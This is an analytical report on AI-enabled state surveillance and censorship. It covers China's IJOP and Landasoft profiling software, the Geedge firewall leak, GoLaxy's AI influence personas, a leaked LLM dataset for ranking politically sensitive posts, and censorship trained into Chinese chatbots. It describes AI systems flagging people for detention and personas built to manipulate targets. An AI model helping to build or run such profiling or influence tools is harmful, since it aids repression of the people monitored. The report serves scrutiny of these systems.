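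The developers had included two sample missions in the code as test data. One concerned a suspect called "Zhang San", a stock name like John Smith, who had repeatedly appeared in "inappropriate locations" and seemed strongly religious. The suspect may have been invented, but the sample shows what kind of report the developers expected the system to send.

Most of the behaviour the app flagged had no clear connection with violence, and much of it was legal. Human Rights Watch found no Chinese law that limited time spent abroad or made using WhatsApp a crime. The government describes the surveillance as counter-terrorism, and the app also prompted officers to look for violent videos and for the families of suicide bombers.

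Most of the alerts seem to have followed fixed rules, although Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced methods. The rules created a lot of work for officials because every alert required a visit or an interview, and one official described colleagues whose eyes were red with tiredness. The app scored officials on how well they completed these tasks.

The code contained no list of detainees, so Human Rights Watch used interviews to learn how individuals were affected. A woman it calls Inzhu said that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during one of his trips to Xinjiang. She said he told them the phone had come with the app installed, and that they asked for a receipt and soon afterwards took him to a camp. WhatsApp is on the code's list of "suspicious" tools, but an officer searching the phone by hand could have made the same decision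 without the IJOP.

According to the account of a man called Alim, an alarm went off when he tried to enter a shopping centre after his release from detention. The police told him to avoid public places because their list changed every day. After a second alarm, at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks. His case shows that the system was in operation and restricted an identifiable person, and that it led him to restrict himself further.

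### The Landasoft files

Human Rights Watch had examined the part of the IJOP that officers used. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) uses the Landasoft files to describe more of the central software. Besides the emails, the AP had a leaked copy of the program and interviewed 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang.

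For years, Landasoft sold the Xinjiang police an IBM program called i2, which analyses links between people. It then built its own version, which a project manager described in an email as based on i2. The company signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015.

The software drew on a central police database to compile a file on each person, adding tags such as "went on pilgrimage", "studied abroad" or "goes out at night". Administrators questioned the people concerned, worked out a risk score and decided whom to detain. Often they started from 100 points and deducted some for a beard, for being between 15 and 55, or for being Uyghur. These scores could be calculated by hand, but the software assembled the facts about millions of people and produced the lists.

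In May 2017, Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom officials had put in charge of collecting information in her building, watched a young official use the program. The official clicked a button labelled "Push Alert", the screen filled with names, and the official explained that the police would detain and interrogate these people. According to leaked documents, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week that year, and most of them were detained.

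One of the people it flagged was Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, who had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought there had been a mistake until he looked her up in the IJOP. An officer made her sign a confession, and she was sent to a camp. It also flagged a young police officer who had forced many people into the camps.

The system made errors that its users were not supposed to question. Emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated as high-risk could go free. A former officer who checked identity cards found that cameras often misidentified people. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, said officers were told that "computers cannot lie".

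Together, the files and witnesses establish that the state bought the software, that it was running and that officials used it to detain named individuals. They don't establish how many detentions the software caused. Sidik and five other former officers and administrators said that officials had set arrest quotas. Such quotas would have required officers to arrest people even without the software, though perhaps not the same people.

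It is also unclear how the suppliers divided the work. The procurement notices list a CETC subsidiary as the supplier of the IJOP, while the AP found that Landasoft's software powered it. Both can be true if CETC was the main contractor and Landasoft provided the part that analysed the data, but neither investigation explains the arrangement.

Landasoft did not respond to the AP. IBM said it had ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014 and knew of no dealings between Landasoft and the Xinjiang police. Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in 2018. Amazon said Landasoft had used its services very little, and not for the software used in the crackdown. Microsoft said any Landasoft data had been deleted. The Xinjiang government said it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and targets no ethnic group, and it denied any large-scale abuse.

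The classified blueprints concern an older project, the Golden Shield, which digitised Chinese policing. In 2009 IBM worked on the project's second phase with Huadi, a state-owned contractor. One blueprint listed the aim as "Consolidate Communist Party rule" and described databases intended to track hundreds of thousands of people online. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it did not know of any present abuse. A blueprint cannot show whether the finished databases worked as planned.

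### Geedge Networks and the exported firewall

The Great Firewall is the set of systems China uses to filter its internet. Fang Binxing, often called its father, founded Geedge Networks in 2018 and recruited many of its engineers from MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 11 September 2025, files from Geedge and MESA appeared online.

News reports usually give the size of the leak as more than 500 gigabytes. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* puts the total at about 600 gigabytes, but a single archive of software packages accounts for nearly 500 of them. The remaining 116 or so contain the documents, work tickets and source code. The research group InterSecLab received more than 100,000 of the documents before the public release and analysed them with partners including Amnesty International and several news organisations.

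Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecom companies install in their networks. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes how it can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. The gateway inspects passing data for signs of a particular website, app or VPN, and can block or slow traffic that matches a rule. Another program, Cyber Narrator, analyses people's behaviour and contacts, and officials can use what they learn to write new rules.

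Besides blocking websites, the gateway can locate mobile phone users in real time, examine all the traffic around a protest, infect users with malware and give each user a "reputation score", according to an InterSecLab passage quoted by OSnews. A client may not have used all of these functions. It may, for example, have bought the gateway for its website filter and never turned on the scores.

InterSecLab found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar and with a fifth country that it could not identify. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) summarises what the files reveal about each:

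- **Kazakhstan** was the first foreign government to become a client. The system monitored discussion there while President Tokayev, who took office in 2019, was promoting a "state that listens".
- **Ethiopia** followed around 2021, after war had broken out in Tigray. The researchers concluded that the authorities used the system to detect and respond to unrest.
- **Pakistan** turned to Geedge in 2023, when the Canadian company Sandvine left. Geedge built on the hardware that Sandvine had installed.
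- **Myanmar** also began in 2023, two years after the military coup. Geedge helped the junta to block 55 apps, including Signal, WhatsApp and several VPNs.

Myanmar is the most concrete case, because it connects the product to specific apps that people could no longer use. The effect in Pakistan is harder to isolate. The campaign group Access Now recorded 21 internet shutdowns there in 2024, but a government can order a shutdown without Geedge's equipment.

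According to the files, Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar, had Geedge hardware in its data centres. Frontiir denies helping with censorship or surveillance. The Globe and Mail, one of the newspapers that examined the leak, received no reply from any of Geedge's partner providers. Geedge used licensing software from the French group Thales to limit how long clients could run its products. Thales said this software was unrelated to the surveillance functions.

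Researchers partly disagree about whether the exports give China access to foreign data. InterSecLab found that Geedge's staff in China managed client systems remotely and that students at MESA received data about the clients' internet users. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), states that the documents do not show anyone using a hidden back door. Both may be correct, because a company that maintains a system with its client's permission does not need a back door.

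The strongest evidence that Geedge's technology is in use comes from the source code. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026), Ablove, Walker and colleagues built and ran a working copy of the gateway. They looked for traits that would identify it on a real network, such as its unusual way of generating random numbers, and found the same traits in parts of the Great Firewall.

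The match covers only part of the Great Firewall. When someone types in a web address, their computer asks where to find the site, and the firewall can send back a false answer. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* reports that researchers know of three systems in China that do this, and that only one of them behaves like Geedge's code. The gateway was poorly built, and in one case a database update caused a central component to restart.

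In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) also used the leak to test censorship from outside. They extracted about 6.9 million domain names from the files and checked them in five locations. The paper's figures imply that about 319,000 of these names were censored, or less than 5 per cent, so a name's presence in Geedge's files does not prove that anyone blocked it. Of the censored names, nearly 299,000, or 93.7 per cent, were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers use most.

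Little of this requires AI. A gateway can block Signal with fixed rules, and the code tests confirm the filtering but not the more ambitious analysis of people. The main evidence for this analysis is a project that Geedge began in Xinjiang in 2022 with MESA and the Academy. Its engineers used Cyber Narrator to graph each person's relationships from contacts, online groups, apps and websites. The system could send an alert when a targeted person entered a certain area, changed SIM cards, called abroad or used a VPN. It could also map the locations of a monitored group's members and detect unusual gatherings.

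Several of these triggers resemble those in the 2017 police app, IJOP. Officers using that app had to ask people in person which apps they used, while equipment inside the network can detect a VPN as soon as someone connects to it. Global Voices describes the Xinjiang work as testing, so it is evidence that the state helped build the system, but not that police detained anyone because of it.

### Predicting dissent with too few chips

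Benson and Goldstein searched the same files for plans to use LLMs. Meeting minutes and progress reports show Geedge's researchers exploring how a model could combine location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of people considered "harmful". The researchers aimed to predict what these people would do next and with whom.

Training and running large models requires graphics processing units (GPUs), and the United States began restricting exports of the best ones to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China a slower version, the A800, until another rule stopped those sales a year later. In the files from 2024, the latest in the leak, Geedge's researchers complain of "GPU limitations". They turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts as links, such as "this phone belongs to this man" and "this man attended this school". They also looked for ways to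 adapt existing models in two stages on the A800s they already had.

Benson and Goldstein conclude that the export rules slowed Geedge down, and they want stricter ones. The documents support the claim that Geedge was short of chips, but it is less certain how much of the shortage was due to American policy. As Benson and Goldstein explain, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and many start-ups were competing for the same supply. A small company might have struggled to get enough chips in any case. Washington has since allowed sales of some better chips to vetted Chinese customers, though Beijing blocked the first large orders.

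It is also unclear how much the shortage of computing power protected anyone. It may have prevented more sophisticated predictions without preventing arrests. Geedge fell back on recording who is linked to whom, and in Xinjiang that kind of information was already enough for the IJOP to send officers to investigate people because a relative had a new phone number.

The files show that Geedge wanted to predict dissent and researched how to do it. They do not contain a finished predictor with a known accuracy, and Benson and Goldstein acknowledge that it is unclear what the system can now do. Even an inaccurate system could do harm, because the police might act on its mistakes.

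### GoLaxy's profiles and personas

A month before the Geedge files appeared, the same Vanderbilt team published documents from GoLaxy, another Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy's product collects what people post on social media, builds a profile of each target, and then starts a conversation designed to influence that person, using an AI persona, a fictitious user that adapts to the target.

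Profiles in the IJOP helped officers decide whom to question, while GoLaxy's are meant to shape the messages a machine produces. The same design could serve ordinary foreign propaganda or be used to mislead and isolate a government's critics, which would be repression.

*The GoLaxy Documents*, from the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, presents GoLaxy as a company that deploys AI propaganda at scale. Benson and Goldstein, from the same team, write more cautiously that the company "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and military bodies. Internal files are reliable evidence of what a company designed and what it told its customers. To prove that a persona reached anyone, investigators need to find its posts, as OpenAI did when it traced an obscure hashtag from a user's status report to real accounts.

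### A dataset for sorting sensitive posts

The clearest leaked example of an LLM used for censorship is a dataset whose owner nobody has identified. The pseudonymous security researcher NetAskari found the dataset, whose latest entries date from December 2024, on an unprotected Baidu server, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025). Baidu rents out servers, so it did not necessarily create the data.

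The dataset contains about 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts that tell a model how to classify and rank them. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts it at 300 gigabytes and describes 38 categories. The dataset seems to be meant mainly for sorting material for public opinion monitoring, whereas the censorship built into Chinese chatbots limits what the models themselves will write.

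The instructions resemble an ordinary chatbot prompt. The model is told to look for content about politics, social life or the military and treat it as "highest priority", AINews reports. The subjects include pollution, labour disputes, rural poverty, Taiwan and satire about current leaders.

One of the items that TechCrunch describes is a complaint about corrupt police who extort money from entrepreneurs. Suppose that a restaurant owner posts: "Third visit this month. We paid again, and the receipt says 'tea'." A filter that searches for banned words would probably let this through, because it mentions neither the police nor corruption. The program inserts the post into a prompt that lists the categories, and the LLM infers from the context what the owner is complaining about. It might return a category for official misconduct and the highest priority. (The post and the category name are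 invented, but the task is the one that the prompts describe.)

The complaint would probably then be deleted automatically, queued for a human censor or included in a report to officials. Deletion would silence one complaint, but a report naming the owner could bring the same police back to the restaurant. Nothing published about the dataset establishes which of these happened, whether the program kept writers' names, or how often the model was wrong.

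It is unclear what the 133,000 items were for. TechCrunch describes them as examples fed into a model, which could mean that engineers used them to train or test it, or that they were real posts the model was processing. The files reportedly total 300 gigabytes, an average of more than two megabytes per item. That is thousands of times more than a short post needs, so the files must include a lot of other material.

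The dataset is therefore good evidence that someone built or was building an LLM to find politically sensitive posts. The owner might be a government office, a contractor or an internet company preparing to meet its legal duty to remove banned content. Any of the three would make this state censorship, but only the first two would show that a government body had commissioned the tool.

### The Zhangjiakou dashboard

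NetAskari later found another unprotected system, which contained his own name. It was a web dashboard titled "Dynamic Management and Control Platform for Foreigners", for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city that hosted events at the 2022 Winter Olympics. Zheng (2026) reports in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that NetAskari expected the tab for journalists to contain invented data, but it showed passport photographs, phone numbers, visa details and birth dates for almost every foreign correspondent based in Beijing around 2021.

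The dashboard combines records that would reveal little on their own. It logs the carriage and seat of a foreigner arriving by train and adds photographs from the facial recognition gates at ski resorts. It also records petrol purchases, regular shopping places and visits to areas where people submit petitions. The software uses camera images to work out who spends time with whom and maps their relationships. Some journalists are tagged "trackable", so their arrival in the area can trigger a warning to the police.

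This was a demonstration version, which a supplier shows to customers and normally fills with made-up people. This one contained real people, which shows that somebody with access to official records had copied their details into it. NetAskari could verify his own entry. He also recognised acquaintances who had recently been skiing in Zhangjiakou, and the map showed their movements, so the system was receiving some recent data.

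Real data in a demonstration does not prove that officers used the dashboard. Nobody has published a log of police searches or identified a journalist whom police stopped because of a dashboard warning. Zheng writes that the authorities can now "perfectly anticipate" a reporter's itinerary, which goes further than the screenshots support.

NetAskari's earlier work gives reasons for caution. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) examines a 2018 police handbook with screenshots of a similar system in Hunan province. Officers there could track a person's hotel check-ins, train trips and flights with just a login and internal permission, without a court order. But many local officers had not learned to enter data properly, and information could arrive late. NetAskari recalls that police sometimes located him and his colleagues surprisingly quickly on reporting trips to Xinjiang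 and other sensitive areas. The police may have used a working database, or a hotel clerk may have phoned them.

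## Purchase records, job advertisements and country counts

A signed contract would show whether the Zhangjiakou police bought the dashboard that NetAskari found or only saw a demonstration. Governments publish many purchase records, so researchers seldom need to question whether they are authentic. It is harder to tell from these records whether and how a government used what it bought.

### What a purchase record shows

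A government office that wants a surveillance system usually starts with a tender, a public notice that describes what the system must do and often states a maximum price. Suppliers bid, and an award notice names the winner and the price. The office and the winner then sign a contract, the supplier installs the equipment, and the office tests it. Outsiders often see the tender and the award notice but not the test results.

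In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong District, sought a supplier for an "AI middle platform" to analyse 2,300 video sources. Ryan and colleagues report that the town wanted software to detect illegally parked vehicles and street vendors, and to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. Baidu got the work. The alarms could go to the district's "City Brain", a control centre that was reportedly connected to at least 290,000 cameras in 2021.

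The document shows who wanted the system, what they wanted it to do and who would build it. It does not specify which gatherings should set off the alarm, and the alarm could help to prevent a crush at a festival or to stop a protest. A researcher would need a test report, a police log or a witness to learn whether the alarm ever worked and whom officers sent home because of it.

Prices are also easy to misread, because a single sum can cover cameras, cables, servers and years of repairs, with AI as a small part of the total. Economists have used Chinese contracts to estimate the effects of surveillance on protest, but they have to assume that the police received and used what they ordered.

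### AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons

In a study funded by the Human Rights Foundation, Ryan and colleagues combined procurement documents with company filings, police announcements, state media and job advertisements. In the chapter on criminal justice, they caution that they did not examine the claims of officials and vendors in detail, and that some of the claimed capabilities may be "marketing and propaganda".

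This caveat applies most to LLMs. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many public bodies announced that they had adopted DeepSeek:

| Body | Date | Announced use |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou's City Brain | February 2025 | Help with processing the city's data |
| Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu | February 2025 | Analysing suspects' movements and vehicles to guide deployments |
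| Fujian prison administration | March 2025 | Linking facts about prisoners to predict trends and plan "precise management and control" |
| Shanghai prosecutors | March 2025 | Handling criminal cases |
| A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan | Not given | Profiles of drug users and warnings of "abnormal" emotions |

These announcements are weaker evidence than contracts because they don't commit anyone to a price, a delivery date or a test. Local officials were also competing to look modern. Still, many police bureaus made similar announcements, so at least some of them probably installed the model.

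Tenders may be a poor guide to which LLMs the police use. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models, so a police force can download them without buying anything. It might need a contractor only to supply servers or connect the model to police records. Tenders for that work might not name the model, so a researcher who searched for the name could miss the system.

The evidence on prosecutors is better because outsiders have observed a system in use. In 2017 the Communist Party's commission for legal affairs assigned Shanghai to develop software for criminal cases, and the city launched the "206 System" in 2019. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, checks evidence, and assesses how dangerous suspects are and whether they meet the conditions for arrest.

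Two academics with inside access, using data from 2018 to 2021, confirmed that decisions on arrest, bail and detention drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not fully disclose its data, models or accuracy, so defence lawyers had little to challenge.

Shanghai's prosecutors have also trained LLMs on more than 200,000 legal documents. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or prefers probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and complete an approval form. In both published examples, the extra paperwork discourages leniency.

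China's Supreme People's Court told all courts in 2022 to develop an AI system by 2025, but insisted that AI would only assist judges. In 2024, a Shenzhen court announced a system that drafts judgments from points the judge has confirmed. The court started using it for civil and commercial suits and plans to extend it to all cases.

Some prison surveillance systems are meant to read prisoners' emotions as well as track their movements. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who supposedly looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. The vendor Tipsoft advertises scores for how dangerous and how "vicious" a prisoner is, but the advertisement doesn't show that any prison relies on them.

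One company, iFlyTek, appears at every stage. It began in 1999 with voice recognition, and the government has used its technology extensively for surveillance and police work. It developed the 206 System, which one of its subsidiaries still maintained in August 2025. By October 2024 its LLM, Spark, was in 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts. This is good evidence of the company's reach, but the count does not show what each court does with the model.

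Much of this is not repression in itself. Brazilian courts have reportedly developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs, and since 2020 judges in two Malaysian states have had software that recommends sentences. In China, however, the Communist Party controls the police, prosecutors and courts, so almost nobody can overrule the software in a political case. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so most defendants had little chance of acquittal with or without AI. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI increases existing dangers rather than creating new kinds.

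They also warn that the 206 System will probably entrench bias against Uyghurs, because it learned from past cases. This is a reasonable inference from how the state treats Uyghurs, not a measurement. Testing it would require comparing the system's recommendations for Uyghur and Han suspects accused of similar offences.

### Language models for minority languages

State-funded researchers have openly stated the political purpose of developing LLMs in minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, about 6 million Tibetans, about 6 million Mongolians and fewer than 2 million Koreans. These groups are too small to make advanced models in their languages profitable. The Ministry of Education therefore set up a national laboratory in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops LLMs in all four languages.

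According to its website, the laboratory wants to use the models to analyse public opinion. It warns that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity, and calls monitoring vital to national stability. It plans a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics and feelings in text, pictures and video, issue early warnings and support decisions.

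Ryan and colleagues write that the government is developing such tools and "in some cases already testing" them. Until the tools work, companies need people who can read the posts. One job advertisement in the study is for a content reviewer who knows Tibetan and Uyghur.

In a September 2025 procurement notice, the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan LLM onto servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. This implies that the model already existed, but not that anyone uses it to monitor Tibetans. A phone company could also use it for customer service.

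In 2025 the border city of Khorgos got a DeepSeek-based government service that can supposedly understand and answer questions in Uyghur and Kazakh. This may not contradict the claim that commercial models are too weak for surveillance, because answering routine questions about permits is easier than recognising a veiled complaint.

The laboratory describes its monitoring research as applying equally to minority regions in China and to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than a million people speak Uyghur in Central Asia and Turkey, and the same model can sort posts from Ürümqi and Istanbul. The stated aim is evidence of an interest in monitoring people abroad, but not of any particular operation.

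The same chapter's argument about satellites that analyse images on board is weaker. The developers of one, launched for Xinjiang, listed agriculture, security, tourism and environmental protection among its uses. Ryan and colleagues stress that such satellites pass over Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong at about the same time each day. But a satellite in this type of orbit passes over most of the planet, so its path alone is not evidence of whom the operator is watching. Ryan and colleagues say only that the satellites could "in principle" track sensitive sites and population movements automatically.

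### The market for censorship

Large Chinese companies sell censorship tools to smaller ones. Tencent, for example, sells Tianyu, a platform that checks text, images, audio and video. Tencent uses the same technology on its own services, including WeChat.

Baidu's product divides the work between software and people. A model estimates the probability that an upload breaks a rule. Depending on the result, the system blocks it, limits its spread or queues it for a human reviewer, who deals with satire and coded language. Engineers then use the reviewers' decisions to retrain the model. Customers who must keep their data in-house can install the whole system on their own servers.

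Some of these products assess more than individual posts. Tencent's system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour, with heavier penalties for repeat offenders, and one version checks nicknames, group chats and announcements inside a company. Baidu reports that it has cooperated with police in more than 100 criminal cases, so a channel from the platform to the police exists. The tools involved focus on fraud and cybercrime, however, so the figure does not measure how often a political post leads to a police visit.

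Smaller vendors sell to the government too. Eefung, a company in Changsha, offers software for monitoring public opinion. Its sales page claims that one product makes writing reports for clients more than ten times as efficient. A sales page is weak evidence for that figure, though it may hold for routine summaries.

Job advertisements help check such claims, because a company has little reason to advertise for work that its software already does. Ryan and colleagues examined advertisements for content reviewers from 2025 (a sample of 100 according to the chapter, more than 100 according to their summary). Employers wanted "political acumen" and a sense for which news might become sensitive. Most jobs required little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840.

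Companies also expected reviewers to improve the automated censorship software by reporting harmless posts it had blocked, banned posts it had missed, and new slang. The reviewers' managers, who typically earned 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, needed to know about databases and system design.

The sample shows that human reviewers remained in demand, but not whether their number is rising or falling. Measuring that would require a comparable sample from before LLMs, or staff figures from the companies. The advertisements also don't show how many people a company hired or what share of posts the software deleted on its own.

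### Two billion dollars in eleven African countries

In a study published in March 2026, the Institute of Development Studies in Britain and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on "smart city" surveillance, meaning cameras in public spaces connected to control centres with facial recognition or number-plate readers. The Open Society Foundation funded the study, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

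The total is a minimum. According to a footnote in Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. Nigeria (over $470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million) make up more than half of the total.

The 2026 study's spending figure for the Mauritius project probably includes money that Mauritius has yet to pay. It is nearly identical to the Hoover Institution's figure for the project's cost, which is $455 million spread over twenty years, or about $23 million a year.

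Totals also depend on what researchers include. *Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023), from the same two organisations, identified at least $2.7 billion in Nigerian surveillance contracts for 2013 to 2022, more than the 2026 total for all 11 countries. The earlier study covered surveillance technology in general, not only smart cities.

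The discrepancy over Zambia is harder to explain. A 2025 report by the African Digital Rights Network, cited by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, put Zambia's spending on "safe cities" at over $350 million. The 2026 study ranks Kenya third with $219 million, so its figure for Zambia must be lower or missing.

The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries. Firms from Israel, South Korea and the United States also sold equipment. But the study was designed to find Chinese systems, as its subtitle, "Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries", shows. The organisations' wider survey of five African countries, announced in the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), found sellers in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel as well as China.

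Chinese state-linked banks lend governments much of the money for these systems. In a typical deal described by Semafor, the Export-Import Bank of China might lend $250 million on condition that the government buys cameras from Hikvision and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE. Nigeria's police project was similar, with ZTE and Hikvision as contractors. The government paid 15 per cent and borrowed the other 85 per cent, about $399 million, according to TechAfrica News (2026). The loans make the systems affordable at first but leave the buyer dependent on the supplier for repairs and upgrades.

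The evidence that governments use the systems politically varies by country:

- **Uganda.** Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study, states in CIVICUS's *AI* (2026) that the authorities use facial recognition to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. A separate report by the group Unwanted Witness, described by Kisakye, alleges that Huawei helped the state to get into the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of the opposition leader Robert Kyagulanyi in 2018. That would be hacking, and it reveals nothing about the cameras.
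- **Zimbabwe.** Wakabi makes the same claim about Zimbabwe. But Inter Press Service's summary of the study is more cautious, reporting that government critics *fear* that facial recognition is used to target them. Such fear is not evidence that anyone has searched for their faces.
- **Mozambique.** The government has put cameras in places where the opposition is strong. This could be deliberate. It could also happen if the government put cameras in the biggest cities and the opposition had its supporters there, so a map of crime and population would help to separate the two explanations.
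- **Egypt.** The new capital has a network of 6,000 facial recognition cameras. CIVICUS cites the view that the government wants to prevent another uprising like that of 2011, which is an interpretation of the motive.
- **Senegal and Zambia.** The researchers argue that neither country faces a threat that would justify the expense. This casts doubt on the official reason for buying the systems but does not establish a political one.

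The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced crime or terrorism. One of them, Tony Roberts, told ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, that they had not seen any government try to measure the effect. The cameras may therefore have reduced some crimes without anyone knowing. This is still a serious criticism of the governments, which borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars for public safety and did not check whether the systems improved it.

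### How a country enters a count

Country counts are even less direct evidence. The best known is the AI Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein published in 2019 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Feldstein searched news reports, company material and other public sources for smart city platforms, facial recognition and "smart policing". He counted a country if a source showed its government using at least one of these for surveillance.

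Feldstein's index found governments using AI for surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including about half of the advanced democracies and a smaller share of the closed autocracies. It did not separate legitimate from illegitimate use, so a city searching for stolen cars counted the same as one searching for dissidents. It could also have missed use by secretive governments, which may partly explain why the share was higher among democracies. The index is now seven years old and predates the spread of LLMs.

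Later counts for Africa vary with the definition used. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine countries with Chinese-backed smart city surveillance, and omits Nigeria, the largest buyer in the 2026 spending study. The Hoover Institution counts twelve countries south of the Sahara with a "Safe City". Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* finds sixteen governments using Huawei's surveillance technology. These counts could be mistaken for a rising trend, when the increase reflects only different definitions.

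Freedom House's yearly *Freedom on the Net* scores each country out of 100 on 21 questions about internet freedom, so a government can lose points without using any AI. The 2023 edition covered 70 countries and made AI its main theme. Freedom House warned that AI made censorship, surveillance and disinformation faster and cheaper (Taipei Times, 2023). But internet freedom had already been falling for over a decade, and Freedom House also blamed more traditional means of repression, according to The Standard's *AI accelerates internet freedom decline, report finds*.

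The newest edition of Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net*, published in 2026, found that conditions had worsened in 16 countries and improved in 8. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) had recorded 27 declines and 17 gains. Freedom House had paused its coverage of 34 countries, which cut the total from 72 to 38, so the lower number of declines does not show that fewer governments were cracking down. The share of countries in decline rose from about 38 to 42 per cent, but that comparison is also unreliable because the two editions cover different sets of countries.

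The 2026 overview does not count governments that use AI for surveillance. Its section on AI is mainly about regulation, including laws that officials have used against the press. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, the authorities used a law against AI-generated impersonation and disinformation to detain two journalists who had reported on a video accusing the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

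Readers often assume that a government with surveillance technology uses it for repression, because the same countries appear in reports on the technology and reports on repression. Kenya is the third-largest buyer in the African study and also had the steepest fall in *Freedom on the Net 2025*. Freedom House attributes that fall to an internet shutdown of about seven hours and the arrest of hundreds of people during the tax protests of June 2024. These findings don't show that police used cameras to find the protesters, because officers can make arrests in a crowd without cameras.

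Headlines also encourage readers to infer repression from purchases. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) uses the $2 billion total as evidence that governments now acquire the tools of tyranny as software bought on credit. Yet Mauritius accounts for almost a quarter of that total, and the Hoover Institution describes it as a celebrated example of African democracy, while finding much to criticise in the project's secrecy. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) lists price, availability, gaps in infrastructure and local security threats among the reasons for buying. A government can buy cameras for these reasons and later use them against its critics.

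A large number of facial recognition projects may be weak evidence of political use. In Brazil, the monitoring project O Panóptico had counted 535 such projects by April 2026, in areas with about 97 million people. CIVICUS reports wrongful identifications there, particularly of people of colour. These are a serious harm, but they are not evidence that police were looking for the government's opponents.

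A country without purchase records may still be using AI to monitor people. An anonymous interviewee told CIVICUS that governments do not need sophisticated or expensive AI, because readily available tools can already collect and analyse what people post. A police office that does this with a free model on a computer it already owns will not appear in any tender.

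## Tests of censorship built into language models

A free model does not appear in tenders, but anyone can test it. Researchers ask a chatbot the same question many times, in several languages, and count how often it refuses to answer or leaves something out. This kind of test, called an audit, does not require a leak or the developer's cooperation. It shows what the model itself will write, but not how well it sorts other people's posts.

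### How a state can shape a chatbot's answers

An LLM first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. If the developer removes every page about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the model will produce little information about it. If only official accounts remain, the model will learn those. The effect can differ between languages, because a model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text.

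The developer then trains the model further, using examples of good answers or people's ratings of its answers. This stage makes a chatbot polite and helpful, but it can also teach the model to decline questions about Xi Jinping or to repeat the official position. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so everyone who downloads the model also gets any censorship it learned.

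Finally, the company that runs the service can add filters that are separate from the model. One program checks the user's question before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer as it appears. The downloadable version of the model usually doesn't include these filters, so someone who runs it elsewhere avoids them.

### What China requires

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) describes China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator counted 238 services that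 completed this process in 2024.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, contains the detailed thresholds. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlyTek, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

| Stage | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Exclude any source with more than 5% illegal or undesirable content, and check again after collecting the data |
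| Checking training data by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, with a 96% pass rate |
| Checking training data by software | At least 10% of the data, with a 98% pass rate |
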